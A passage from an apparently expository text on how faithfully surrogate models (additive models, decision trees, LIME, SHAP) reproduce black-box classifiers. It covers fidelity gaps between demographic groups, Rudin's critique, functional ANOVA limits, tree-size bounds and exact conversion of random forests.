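If 90% of the bank's applicants are salaried and 10% are self-employed, the tree could score 92% overall while matching the network on 94% of salaried applicants but only 74% of self-employed ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a single model fitted to several populations is biased towards the largest.

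Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in data on income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They compared the sexes in the income and intensive-care data, and racial groups in the bar exam and reoffending data. For each data set, they explained a neural network and a logistic regression using an additive model and a small decision tree as global students, as well as local methods including LIME.

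The gaps were largest for the neural network for bar exam results, where the data include five racial groups. Agreement for the worst-served group was 21.4 percentage points below the overall average with LIME, 13.5 below with the additive student and 11.5 below with the tree. For intensive care and reoffending, no method left any group more than 1.2 points below average. The group with the lowest fidelity was often, but not always, a minority.

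For intensive care, however, agreement rates understated how much the explanations' fidelity differed between groups. When a tree was used to explain the logistic regression that nearly always predicted survival, agreement differed between men and women by only 1.2 points, but the AUC differed by 8.1 points.

Uneven errors matter especially to someone using a student to check for discrimination. Suppose the network approves 60% of men and 50% of women, while the tree approves 58% of men and 55% of women. The tree's average error is −2 points for men and +5 for women, so it shows a gap of 3 points instead of the network's 10. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gaps, here 7 points, always equals the difference between the student's average errors for the two groups.

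Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so a student can describe a group well overall even if it describes the individuals in it badly. On the income data, LIME's agreement with the neural network differed between men and women by 20.6 points, but its average error differed by only 0.8. An auditor could have used these explanations to estimate the network's overall gap between the sexes quite well, even though the individual explanations were much less reliable for one sex than the other.

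*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied LIME to simulated data with two groups to find out what causes the gaps. When the network did not use group membership as a feature, raising the smaller group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% left the gap at about 0.2 points. Changing how the outcome depended on the features in one group had a much larger effect. As this relationship became more different between the groups, the gap grew from 3.7 to 27.6 points for one version of the network, but stayed below 1 point for logistic regression.

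On the real income data, Mhasawade and colleagues found gaps of roughly 7 to 8 points for neural networks. Balagopalan and colleagues found a far larger gap, 20.6 points, with the same method and data set. The two studies used different networks and LIME settings, so an analyst can't rely on a published gap for a method and has to measure it for each teacher and student.

Fidelity gaps between groups are harder to remove than to measure. Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets by refitting LIME's local models with extra weight on the points the models had first got wrong. Giving the tree equal numbers of examples from each group mostly didn't help. Another option is to fit a separate student for each group. In an example from *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), separate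 trees explain one random forest that predicts long-term unemployment, and the tree for German job-seekers includes older age as an additional risk factor.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no fidelity score is high enough when a decision seriously affects someone's life. Her argument runs as follows:

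1. If a readable model matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead and would not need the black box.
2. Any explanation that people need alongside a black box must therefore be wrong about some inputs.
3. If people can't tell whether an explanation is right in a particular case, they can't trust it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
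4. If they can't trust the explanation, they can't trust the black box either.

She concludes that people should use an interpretable model from the start. She adds that simple models tend to predict about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features.

An exact, readable copy would make the original unnecessary. The claim about particular cases is weaker, because the bank can run both models on any application and find the 8% where the tree gets the network's decision wrong. When the two models agree, this check can't establish that they did so for the same reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

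Distrusting the explanation also need not mean distrusting the network. Repayment records could give the bank good evidence that the network predicts well, even if nobody had explained it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) puts the point more cautiously, saying that people cannot trust an explanation that differs from the black box "often enough", which makes the acceptable error rate a matter of judgement. It also objects that a developer who adds an explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

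Interpretable models lose more accuracy on some tasks than on others. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. She also reports that three rules using only age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS score. But in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box predicted outcomes with an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model trained directly on those outcomes. The black box therefore ranked about 17 more pairs in every thousand correctly. Whether that justifies using a model nobody can read depends on how much harm a wrong ranking does.

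Rudin's advice is also of limited use to people who didn't choose the model. The researchers who studied the Chicago Police Department's score could not replace it with a readable one, and neither could the ProPublica journalists who investigated COMPAS. Rudin criticises ProPublica for concluding from a linear approximation that COMPAS depended on race, when it may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Her criticism is a reason for auditors to test their student models more carefully, but they still need a way to study a model that its owner keeps secret.

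A more general reply is that an explanation can be useful without being exact. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares such explanations to scientific models, which leave things out on purpose and still help people understand the world. The comparison holds only if users know where the explanation departs from the original model. An engineer who ignores air resistance can predict which calculations will be less accurate, but a loan officer who knows only that a tree is 92% faithful has no way to identify the applicants it misdescribes. Rudin herself accepts that approximations can show useful trends, and proposes calling them "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

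The bank's 92% might therefore be enough for a summary of the network's main tendencies, provided that it is well above the baselines and holds for each group of applicants. It would not be enough for letters explaining individual decisions to applicants, because about 800 of every 10,000 applicants would receive reasons from a tree that had reached the opposite decision to the network's. The bank could run both models first and hold back the letters where they disagree, but recipients of the rest might still infer too much from them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an experiment by Lünich and Keller in which students judged simplified tree explanations to be fairer than explanations of complex models, even when the underlying decisions were equally biased.

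## When can a linear or additive student match its teacher?

A linear or additive student adds up one contribution from each feature, so it can match its teacher only to the extent that the teacher's output is also such a sum. *Functional ANOVA*, a statistical decomposition, measures that extent and gives an upper limit on the student's R² that more training data cannot raise.

### Splitting a teacher into effects

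Functional ANOVA writes the teacher as a constant, plus an effect for each single feature, plus interactions between two or more features:

t(x) = t₀ + Σᵢ tᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ tᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, trace the idea to work by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. If the features are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others, each term is an average of the teacher's output minus the simpler terms:

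t₀ = E[t(x)]

tᵢ(xᵢ) = E[t(x) | xᵢ] − t₀

tᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[t(x) | xᵢ, xⱼ] − tᵢ(xᵢ) − tⱼ(xⱼ) − t₀

At the bank, t₀ is the network's average score. The income effect at 30,000 is the average score of applicants with that income, minus t₀. The interaction between income and debt is the average score of applicants with a given income and debt, minus t₀ and the two single-feature effects.

Every effect averages zero over any one of its features, which makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the teacher's output. Write a(x) for the constant plus all the single-feature effects, and V_int for the variance of all the interactions together. For any additive student s,

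E[(t − s)²] = E[(a − s)²] + V_int,

because the interactions are uncorrelated with everything an additive student can express. The best student has s = a, which removes the first term and leaves the second. Its R² is therefore

R² = 1 − V_int / Var(t) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₚ) / Var(t),

where Vᵢ is the variance of feature i's effect. This is the share of the teacher's variance that comes from single-feature effects. *Additive models in high dimensions* gives the general version, in which each of the student's terms may use up to some fixed number of features.

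A linear student also misses any curvature in the effects of single features. Eshbaugh's curve x · sin(x) had a linearity score of about zero, but an additive student could match it exactly because it has only one input. Fitting both a linear and an additive student shows how much of the linear student's error comes from curvature and how much from interactions.

### AND and XOR

Suppose a teacher outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has no missed payments (x₁ = 1) and an income of at least 25,000 (x₂ = 1), and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds for half of applicants, independently of the other. The teacher's output is the logical AND of x₁ and x₂, with an average of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. The average is 1/2 among applicants with x₁ = 1 and 0 among the rest. These are 1/4 above and below the overall average, so the effect of x₁ has a variance of 1/16. The same holds for x₂. The best additive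 student therefore has an R² of (1/16 + 1/16) / (3/16) = 2/3.

Now suppose the teacher approves applicants who meet exactly one of the two conditions (XOR). Half of applicants are approved whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true for x₂. Neither feature has an effect on its own, so the best additive student returns 0.5 for everyone, and its R² is 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND teacher | Best additive student | XOR teacher | Best additive student |
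|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the analyst approves everyone with a score above 0.5, the student of AND gets all four labels right. No linear or additive rule can do this for XOR. Any additive score satisfies s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0). To copy XOR, both scores on the right would have to be above the threshold and both on the left at or below it, so the two sums could not be equal. Three labels out of four are possible, for example with the rule "approve anyone who meets at least one condition". (XOR has a version for many inputs, called parity, which is also hard for decision trees.)

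An analyst who compared only labels would report 100% agreement for the student of AND and 75% for this rule as a copy of XOR. Neither figure reveals the interaction. In the student of AND, a sufficient income adds 0.5 to anyone's score, but in the teacher it adds 1 for applicants with no missed payments and nothing for the others. Under the rule for XOR, meeting a condition never hurts, but in the teacher, applicants who already meet one condition lose their approval if they also meet the other. The analyst could see a problem from R² in both cases, since it is 2/3 for the student of AND and 0 for the rule.

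These figures also depend on how often each condition holds. If each holds independently with probability p, the ceiling for AND is 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.95 when p is 90% and 0.18 when it is 10%. For XOR, the ceiling rises from 0 to 0.78 when p is 90%, although the teacher's rule is the same. The best additive student then gets 99% of labels right, missing only the 1% of applicants who fail both conditions. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, conclude that effects are meaningful only relative to a distribution of inputs.

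Whether an additive student can match its teacher also depends on the scale of the output. In an example from the same paper, the product x₁ · x₂ contains an interaction but its logarithm doesn't, since log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. Similarly, a classifier can be additive in its log-odds but not in its probabilities, because adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73% but a probability of 95% only to 98%. An analyst who reports an interaction should therefore state which output the student was meant to match.

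### How additive are real teachers?

Ferrere and colleagues calculated how much of several teachers' output single-feature effects could reproduce, using the inputs in each data set:

| Task | R² with single-feature effects only |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | about 1 |
| Handwritten digits (probability that the digit is a 3) | 0.54 |
| Connect-4 positions | 0.45 |
| Matches in the video game Dota 2 | 0.36 |
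| Poker hands | 0.003 |

The mushroom teacher had 22 features, but a few of them, above all odour, accounted for most of its predictions. Poker is close to a natural XOR, because what a king adds to the value of a hand depends almost entirely on the other cards. An additive student of the poker teacher would therefore be nearly useless, even though it would be easy to read.

A student's curves can also include traces of interactions. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, using teachers trained on known formulas. One formula included the term |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|. For a given x₄, this term averages 1 / (2|x₄| + 1), so the student's curve for x₄ gained a sharp peak at zero. Readers could not tell from the curve alone that the height of the peak depended on x₃. Another term, x₁x₂, averaged zero for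 every value of either feature and had no visible effect on the curves.

The other formula had no interactions. An additive model trained directly on its values had a typical error of 0.02. A large neural network had an error of 0.14 and its additive student 0.12, while a much smaller network and its student both had 0.46. Since an additive model could fit the formula almost perfectly, the students' larger errors must have come from copying the networks. The large network's student did slightly better than the network, perhaps because it could not copy interactions that the network had wrongly learned.

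### Correlated features

Many of a bank's features are correlated, such as income and rent, which tend to rise together. Ferrere and colleagues describe the extreme case of two binary features that are always equal. A student can put the whole effect on the first, the whole effect on the second, or half on each, and its predictions will be the same on every input that occurs. All these versions have equal fidelity, but a reader would draw different conclusions from each.

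Dependence between features can also hide an interaction. If no applicant in the XOR example meets both conditions, the teacher's output on the three remaining combinations is x₁ + x₂, which a linear student matches exactly.

With weaker correlation, the answer depends on how the analyst defines an effect. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) distinguishes a *marginal* decomposition, which ignores the dependence between features when averaging, from a *conditional* one, which accounts for it. Suppose the teacher is t = x₁ + x₂, and both features follow a bell curve with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The marginal effect of the first feature is x₁. Its conditional effect is 1.9x₁, because x₂ averages 0.9x₁ when x₁ is known. Even if the teacher were t = x₁, which doesn't use x₂, the conditional effect of x₂ would be 0.9x₂.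 Its marginal effect would correctly be 0, but marginal effects average over combinations that seldom occur, such as a very low income with a very high rent.

The formula for the ceiling also fails. For t = x₁ + x₂, the variances of the two marginal effects add up to 2, but the teacher's variance is 3.8. An additive student can still match this teacher perfectly, and with enough data a least-squares fit will find x₁ + x₂. But a student that leaves out x₂ and returns 2x₁ has an R² of 0.95. If the correlation were 0.988, its R² would be 0.994, so a little noise or a penalty on the number of features could make the fit drop x₂.

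In a bicycle-hire dataset, the temperature and the "feels like" temperature have a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the recorded demand wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, left the "feels like" temperature unchanged, and retrained the network. The new student's curves had a bump for both features. When they raised demand at certain levels of humidity, which is only weakly correlated with the other features, they reported that the effect did not spread to other features. They conclude that additive explanations spread an effect across correlated features. However, the network might also have spread the effect, since it learned from the same correlated data, and it is not possible to tell from the student's curves whether the network or the student was responsible.

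### Adding pairwise terms

If a student misses an interaction, the obvious remedy is to add that interaction to the student. Tan and colleagues compared several kinds of student for neural networks trained on five data sets. The scores below measure accuracy on the true outcomes, so they show how much predictive accuracy each student loses but are only indirect evidence of fidelity.

| Data | Teacher | Linear student | Additive student | Additive with pairs | Decision tree |
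|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire (typical error) | 0.38 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loans (typical error) | 1.91 | 3.45 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Telescope readings (AUC) | 94.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | 82.2 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Credit risk (AUC) | 79.4 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |

Pairwise terms cut the error on bicycle hire by 39%, probably because demand peaks at commuting hours on working days but not at weekends. They helped less on loans. For pneumonia and credit risk, even the linear student predicted almost as well as the network, so interactions cannot have contributed much to the network's accuracy there.

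A student needs a very large number of interactions to match some teachers. For the handwritten digits, Ferrere and colleagues increased the student from 674 terms to 2,500, mainly by adding interactions between neighbouring pixels, which raised R² from 0.54 to 0.77. R² reached 0.86 with 10,000 terms, but nobody could read a student that large.

In pairwise students, part of a single-feature curve can also move into a pairwise surface without changing any prediction, so two students with identical outputs can appear to contradict each other. Lengerich and colleagues deal with this by moving as much as possible out of the interactions and into the single-feature effects. This adjustment corrected a model of Californian house prices in which the surface for latitude and longitude had placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. In models that imitated the COMPAS score, it changed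 the single-feature effects considerably, and their size also depended on the input distribution used for the adjustment.

Tan and colleagues tested what people could do with the students by giving each of 50 participants, all with scientific or machine-learning training, one student of the bicycle-hire network. In the main comparison, 24 participants saw either an additive student with five curves or a similarly accurate tree with four levels. In the curve group, 45% ranked all five features correctly, compared with none in the tree group. Three quarters of the curve group noticed that demand peaked in the morning and late afternoon, but nobody in the tree group did. A third of the curve group spotted an error in the data, compared with 8% of the tree group, but each group had only about twelve people, so these percentages represent four people and one person.

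Results differed for smaller students. Everyone who saw a two-level tree could calculate how a change in temperature would alter the prediction, as could five of the six people who saw a linear student with two features, but only one of the seven who saw two additive curves could. However, everyone who saw the linear student also concluded that demand only rises through the day, because a single weight for the hour cannot express two peaks. Curves were better for seeing patterns, and small trees were better for working out individual predictions, which fits the good results for trees in Bastani and colleagues' study.

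### Local linear students

Instead of adding terms, an analyst can ask the student to cover less ground. A smooth teacher is nearly linear close to any one input x₀. For a small change δ,

t(x₀ + δ) ≈ t(x₀) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where gᵢ is the teacher's slope for feature i and the numbers Hᵢⱼ describe how the slopes change. Interactions first appear in the last sum. Halving the neighbourhood halves the linear part but divides the last part by four, so the share of variance that a linear student misses also falls to about a quarter. This argument doesn't work for a random forest, whose output is constant over small regions and jumps between them.

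The local method LIME works in four steps, which Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, set out for images:

1. Divide the image into segments, each of which can be on (visible) or off (hidden).
2. Switch segments on and off at random, fill the hidden ones with their average colour, and run each altered image through the teacher.
3. Give each altered image a weight of √exp(−(d/w)²), where d is its distance from the original and w is the width of the neighbourhood, 0.25 by default.
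4. Fit a linear model to the teacher's probability for one class by minimising the weighted squared error, preferably with few non-zero coefficients.

Sokol and Flach measure distance by the angle between two patterns of visible segments. For an image with 11 segments, this gives an altered copy a weight of 0.98 with one segment hidden, 0.43 with six hidden and 0.02 with ten hidden. The coefficients are meant to show how much each segment raises or lowers the probability.

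The width of the neighbourhood can change the sign of a coefficient. For example, if the teacher is t(x) = x³ − 3x and the student is a straight line fitted with equal weight to every point between −w and w, the best slope is 0.6w² − 3. This slope is −2.4 for w = 1 and +2.4 for w = 3, although each line is the best linear fit on its own interval. The right width depends on the changes of interest, so an applicant who could raise her income by 1,000 needs a different neighbourhood from one who could double hers.

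Hiding a segment of an image is seldom a small change, so interactions between segments can be large. In Sokol and Flach's example, a network gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. The two most important segments had LIME coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the probability was 77%, and revealing the second raised it by just 4 points, far less than its coefficient suggests. Filling the hidden segments with black instead of the average colour also changed the network's leading classes to Siberian husky and chihuahua.

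SHAP, another local method, produces attributions that always add up to the teacher's prediction, so a perfect sum isn't evidence that the teacher is additive. With independent features, it splits each interaction equally between the features involved. For the XOR teacher, each feature gets an attribution of +1/4 if an applicant meets only the first condition, and −1/4 if the applicant meets both. Meeting the first condition therefore counts in favour of one applicant and against the other. Neither explanation shows that the two features interact. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) makes the same criticism of LIME. An analyst can discover the interaction only by comparing explanations across cases.

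### Local trees and curves

Sokol and Flach make the local student more complex by replacing LIME's linear model with a small regression tree, which can express interactions between segments and predict several classes at once. They show that such a tree can match the teacher perfectly under certain conditions. If each segment is either on or off, the number of patterns to match is finite, but 11 segments already allow 2,048 of them. A tree with a leaf for every pattern would match the teacher exactly but would be too large to read.

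Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, fit local students made of straight pieces joined at bends, with products of pieces to represent interactions. They also draw queries directly from the neighbourhood, whereas LIME draws them more widely and then reweights them. An existing method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with an ordinary linear student, so comparing all three separates the effect of the sampling from that of the more flexible student. For a neural network classifying wines, the typical differences between the student's and teacher's probabilities were:

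| Width of neighbourhood | LIME | LEMON | Piecewise student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

In the narrowest neighbourhood, the linear student was as good as the piecewise one, as one would expect with a smooth teacher. The piecewise student did better in wider neighbourhoods. Across five data sets and three types of teacher, its error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement came from better sampling, which did not make the student more complex.

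The comparison with LIME probably exaggerates the gain. Shrestha and colleagues tested all the students on points drawn the same way as the training points for LEMON and the piecewise student, which puts LIME at a disadvantage. Some of LIME's errors exceeded 0.5, the largest error possible for a student that always answers 50%. The 32% reduction against LEMON is therefore the better estimate of how much the extra complexity helped. Shrestha and colleagues say the piecewise student is about as interpretable as a linear one, but they did not test this on readers.

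## When can a decision tree match its teacher?

A decision tree can reproduce any teacher whose features are all yes-or-no questions if it is allowed a leaf for every possible input. With n features this can take 2ⁿ leaves, or about 1.1 trillion for forty features. The important questions are therefore how small a matching tree can be and whether an algorithm can find it.

Trees and additive models fail on different teachers. The XOR teacher approves applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions. Its best additive student has an R² of 0, but a tree with four leaves matches the teacher exactly by testing one condition and then the other.

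### Teachers that need large trees

Parity extends XOR to n features. A teacher that computes parity outputs 1 if an odd number of the features are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the rest. Changing any one feature flips the teacher's output, so if the path to a leaf leaves even one feature untested, half the inputs at that leaf belong to each class. The leaf is then right half the time, whatever its label.

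Only a leaf whose path tests all n features is always right, and it covers a single input, which is a share of 1/2ⁿ. A tree with L leaves has at most L leaves of this kind, and each adds half its share to the 50% that guessing would achieve:

agreement ≤ 1/2 + L / 2ⁿ⁺¹

For 20 features and 1,000 leaves, the limit is 50.05%. Agreement of 90% would take at least 839,000 leaves.

Parity is easy to compute by counting the 1s, but the tree has to be large because each of its tests uses only one feature. With tests such as "at least 7 of the 20 features are 1", a tree could separate all possible counts with 20 tests and 21 leaves. TREPAN's m-of-n tests have this form, but TREPAN builds them from the best single-feature test, and no single feature helps predict parity.

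Few real teachers resemble parity, but many compare features with each other. Suppose a teacher outputs 1 when x₁ > x₂, and the inputs are spread evenly over a unit square. The boundary between the classes is the square's diagonal. A linear rule can represent it with one comparison, x₁ − x₂ > 0, but a tree with single-feature tests can only split the square along horizontal and vertical lines. The tree can cut the square into m vertical strips and split each strip horizontally where the diagonal crosses its middle, which gives 2m leaves. In each strip it misclassifies two small triangles with a combined area of 1/(4m²), so its total error is 1/(4m). An error of 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, and halving the error doubles the number of leaves.

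The analyst can sometimes avoid this problem by giving the tree a better feature. The bank's tree tests debts as a percentage of income. If it had only debts and income as separate amounts, it would need a staircase of tests to draw the same line. But the analyst has to know which combination to supply, and a neural network can use thousands of weighted sums that nobody has named.

### Why greedy search can miss a small tree

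Even when a small matching tree exists, the usual algorithms may not find it. Suppose the bank's network takes forty independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" for half of applicants, and computes the XOR of two of them. At each step, a greedy algorithm picks the single test that best separates approvals from refusals. Half of all applicants are approved, and a first split on any one feature leaves half approved on each side. The gain is therefore zero for all forty features, including the two that determine the output.

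If the algorithm breaks ties at random, it must happen to test one of the two relevant features before the other becomes useful. Only 19% of paths will have tested one of them after four tests. A tree with five levels and up to 32 leaves would therefore agree with the network on about 60% of applicants on average, although a tree with four leaves could agree on all of them. Drawing more queries at each node doesn't help, because splitting on either feature alone would give zero gain even with unlimited data.

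*Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) studies a greedy algorithm that instead splits on the feature with the most *influence*. A feature's influence is the share of inputs for which changing that feature alone changes the teacher's output. In the XOR example, the two relevant features have an influence of 100% and the others have none, so the algorithm finds the four-leaf tree immediately. With a fixed set of records, it usually isn't possible to measure influence, because the records seldom include pairs that differ in only one feature. But an analyst who can query the teacher can create as many such pairs as necessary.

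Splitting on influence has a guarantee. If some tree with k leaves matches the teacher exactly, and inputs are uniformly random, the algorithm reaches an error of at most ε with no more than

k^O(log(k/ε) · log(1/ε)) leaves.

For a fixed error, the exponent grows with the logarithm of k. The O notation omits constants, so the formula can't be used to predict the size of a particular tree, but k raised to the power log₂ k gives an idea of the growth. Its value is 512 for k = 8, about 65,000 for k = 16 and about 69 billion for k = 64.

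Blanc and colleagues also prove that a much better guarantee is impossible. For any error below 50%, there are teachers for which the algorithm builds a tree with about k^(log k) leaves, up to smaller factors in the exponent. If the tree has to match the teacher exactly, its size can be exponential in k.

Standard algorithms such as CART don't use influence, but for *monotone* teachers they choose almost the same splits as an algorithm that does. A teacher is monotone if raising a given feature can only move the output in one direction. A bank's network would be monotone if, for instance, extra income never turned an approval into a refusal and extra debt never turned a refusal into an approval. XOR is not monotone. Other researchers had conjectured that greedy trees for monotone teachers stay close to the smallest possible size, but Blanc and colleagues disproved this for every standard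 greedy algorithm.

These results assume that a small tree matches the teacher exactly, which is unlikely for a neural network. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020) drops that assumption for monotone teachers with independent features. It shows that the standard algorithms come within ε of the error of the best tree with k leaves if they can grow trees with about k^((log k)/ε²) leaves. It also constructs monotone teachers for which some tree with k leaves is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, while a greedy tree is wrong on at least 49% until it has about k^(log k) leaves.

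Those teachers are worst cases, and greedy trees often do well on real data. But these cases show that a low fidelity score from a greedy tree does not prove that every tree of that size would do badly. If the problem is small, an analyst can check by using an exact search to find the best tree of that size. This has become more practical, since Vidal and Ferry report that leading solvers for one common type of optimisation problem are between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

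### Finding a tree in the network's activations

An analyst who has the network's weights can use more than its outputs. Boix-Adserà builds a theory of distillation around this advantage. In his definition, a *PAC-distillation* algorithm receives the teacher itself, weights included, and a random sample of inputs from an unknown distribution P. It must return a student s from a chosen class, such as small decision trees, that satisfies

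Pr[ error(s) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, where error(s) is the share of inputs from P with s(x) ≠ t(x).

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The student may disagree with the teacher on up to a share ε of inputs, and the algorithm may fail with probability up to δ. The algorithm must meet this standard for every teacher in a stated class and every distribution of inputs. In the older theory of PAC-learning, the algorithm sees only labelled examples.

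If the student class can match every teacher in the teacher class as closely as one likes, the number of sample inputs needed is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, however large the two classes are. This result does not limit computing time. When a match may not be possible and the goal is only to find the best available student, some classes need far more data, and for others no finite sample is enough.

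An analyst can copy some networks quickly using queries alone. Suppose a network uses only j of its d features. The analyst finds two inputs with different outputs, then runs a binary search over the features where they differ to find one that affects the output. The search takes about log₂ d queries, or about six for forty features. Once all j relevant features are known, the analyst needs at most 2ʲ more queries to record the network's output for every combination of their values. This method therefore handles the XOR of two features among forty easily, although CART fails to learn it.

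For decision trees in general, finding a match using only queries is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids very long running times in the worst case. Boix-Adserà gets around this by assuming that the network has the *linear representation property*. Write φ(x) for the list of all the network's internal activations on input x. Suppose the network computes the same function as some decision tree. Each path from the top of that tree, whether or not it reaches a leaf, corresponds to an AND of conditions, such as "missed a payment AND debts exceed 20% of income". The property requires that for each of these ANDs there is a list of weights w, with a total size of at most τ, such that

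w · φ(x) = 1 if all the conditions hold for x, and 0 otherwise.

In other words, a weighted sum of activations must reveal whether an input would have reached each node of the hidden tree.

The algorithm starts with single conditions. For each one, it fits a *linear probe*, a linear model that predicts from the activations whether the condition holds. It keeps the conditions that a probe can predict, uses AND to add one more condition to each, and repeats the process. The list stays manageable because probes with small weights can predict only a limited number of ANDs from activations of limited size. The algorithm then finds the best tree that uses only the surviving ANDs. It never ranks tests by how well they separate the teacher's classes, so zero gains don't stop it as they would a greedy algorithm.

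If all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features, the size of the tree, the number of activations, the sizes of the activations and probe weights, and 1/ε. For other distributions, it can also grow as a power of 2ʳ, where r is the depth of the tree. A balanced tree with 32 leaves has a depth of 5, so 2ʳ is 32, but a lopsided tree with the same number of leaves can have a depth of 31, which makes 2ʳ about 2 billion. When inputs are uniform, the algorithm can cut off the deepest branches with little loss because very few inputs reach them. Only about one input in a million reaches a given leaf at depth 20. Under another distribution, most inputs might reach those branches.

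Boix-Adserà tested the method by generating random trees over 100 yes-or-no features, training a neural network to reproduce each one, and trying to recover the tree from the network. There were five trials at each depth:

| Depth of hidden tree | ANDs kept per level | Inputs on which the recovered tree was right | Share of possible ANDs probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 100% in every trial | 3.7% |
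| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% in every trial | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 94% to 100% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97% to 100% | 0.02% |

The method recovered most trees perfectly after probing a tiny fraction of the possible ANDs. But every network in the experiment had learned a small tree, because its training data came from one. Nobody has a similar reason to believe that a network trained on loan records computes a small tree, and the theorem applies only to networks that do. The linear representation property must also hold for every possible input, including combinations of features that never occur. The method also requires access to the activations, so auditors who can only submit queries can't use it. An analyst with access can still try it on an ordinary network and measure the resulting tree's fidelity on new inputs.

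### Converting a forest exactly

A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the prediction. Each test in these trees compares one feature with a threshold, and together the thresholds divide the input space into rectangular cells. The forest's prediction is constant within each cell, so a single tree that separates the cells can match it everywhere, even on continuous features.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, give an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. To minimise depth, it applies a rule to each rectangular region R of the input space:

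- If the forest predicts the same class throughout R, depth(R) = 0.
- Otherwise, depth(R) is the smallest value of 1 + max(depth(R₁), depth(R₂)) over all ways of splitting R into R₁ and R₂ at one of the forest's thresholds.

Different sequences of splits often lead to the same region, so the algorithm stores the answer for each region and reuses it. The number of regions still grows very quickly. With ten features and five thresholds for each, there are about 60 million cells and far more regions. Vidal and colleagues prove that both finding the smallest tree and checking that a given tree matches the forest everywhere are NP-hard.

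The depth of the result can't exceed the combined depth of the forest's trees, since one could attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. For ten trees with three levels each, the limit is 30. The average minimum depth on six data sets was 9.3, but some of the trees had a great many leaves:

| Data | Leaves in the whole forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
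|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 120 | 31 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsar detection | 43 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 |

These trees have the smallest possible depth. Minimising the number of leaves instead reduced the average leaf count from 567 to 227, but made some trees much deeper.

The last column comes from removing every split that has no training examples on one side. This removed 98% of the leaves in the breast cancer tree. Those leaves reproduced the forest's votes for combinations of features that no patient in the training data had, some of which may be impossible, such as being male and pregnant. Pruning doesn't change the prediction for any training example, because each one still ends up in the same leaf. Average accuracy on new data fell from 80.4% to 80.3%, with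 the largest drop on breast cancer, from 95.3% to 94.6%. Most of the size of an exact tree can therefore come from matching the teacher where there are no data. However, a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the teacher everywhere.

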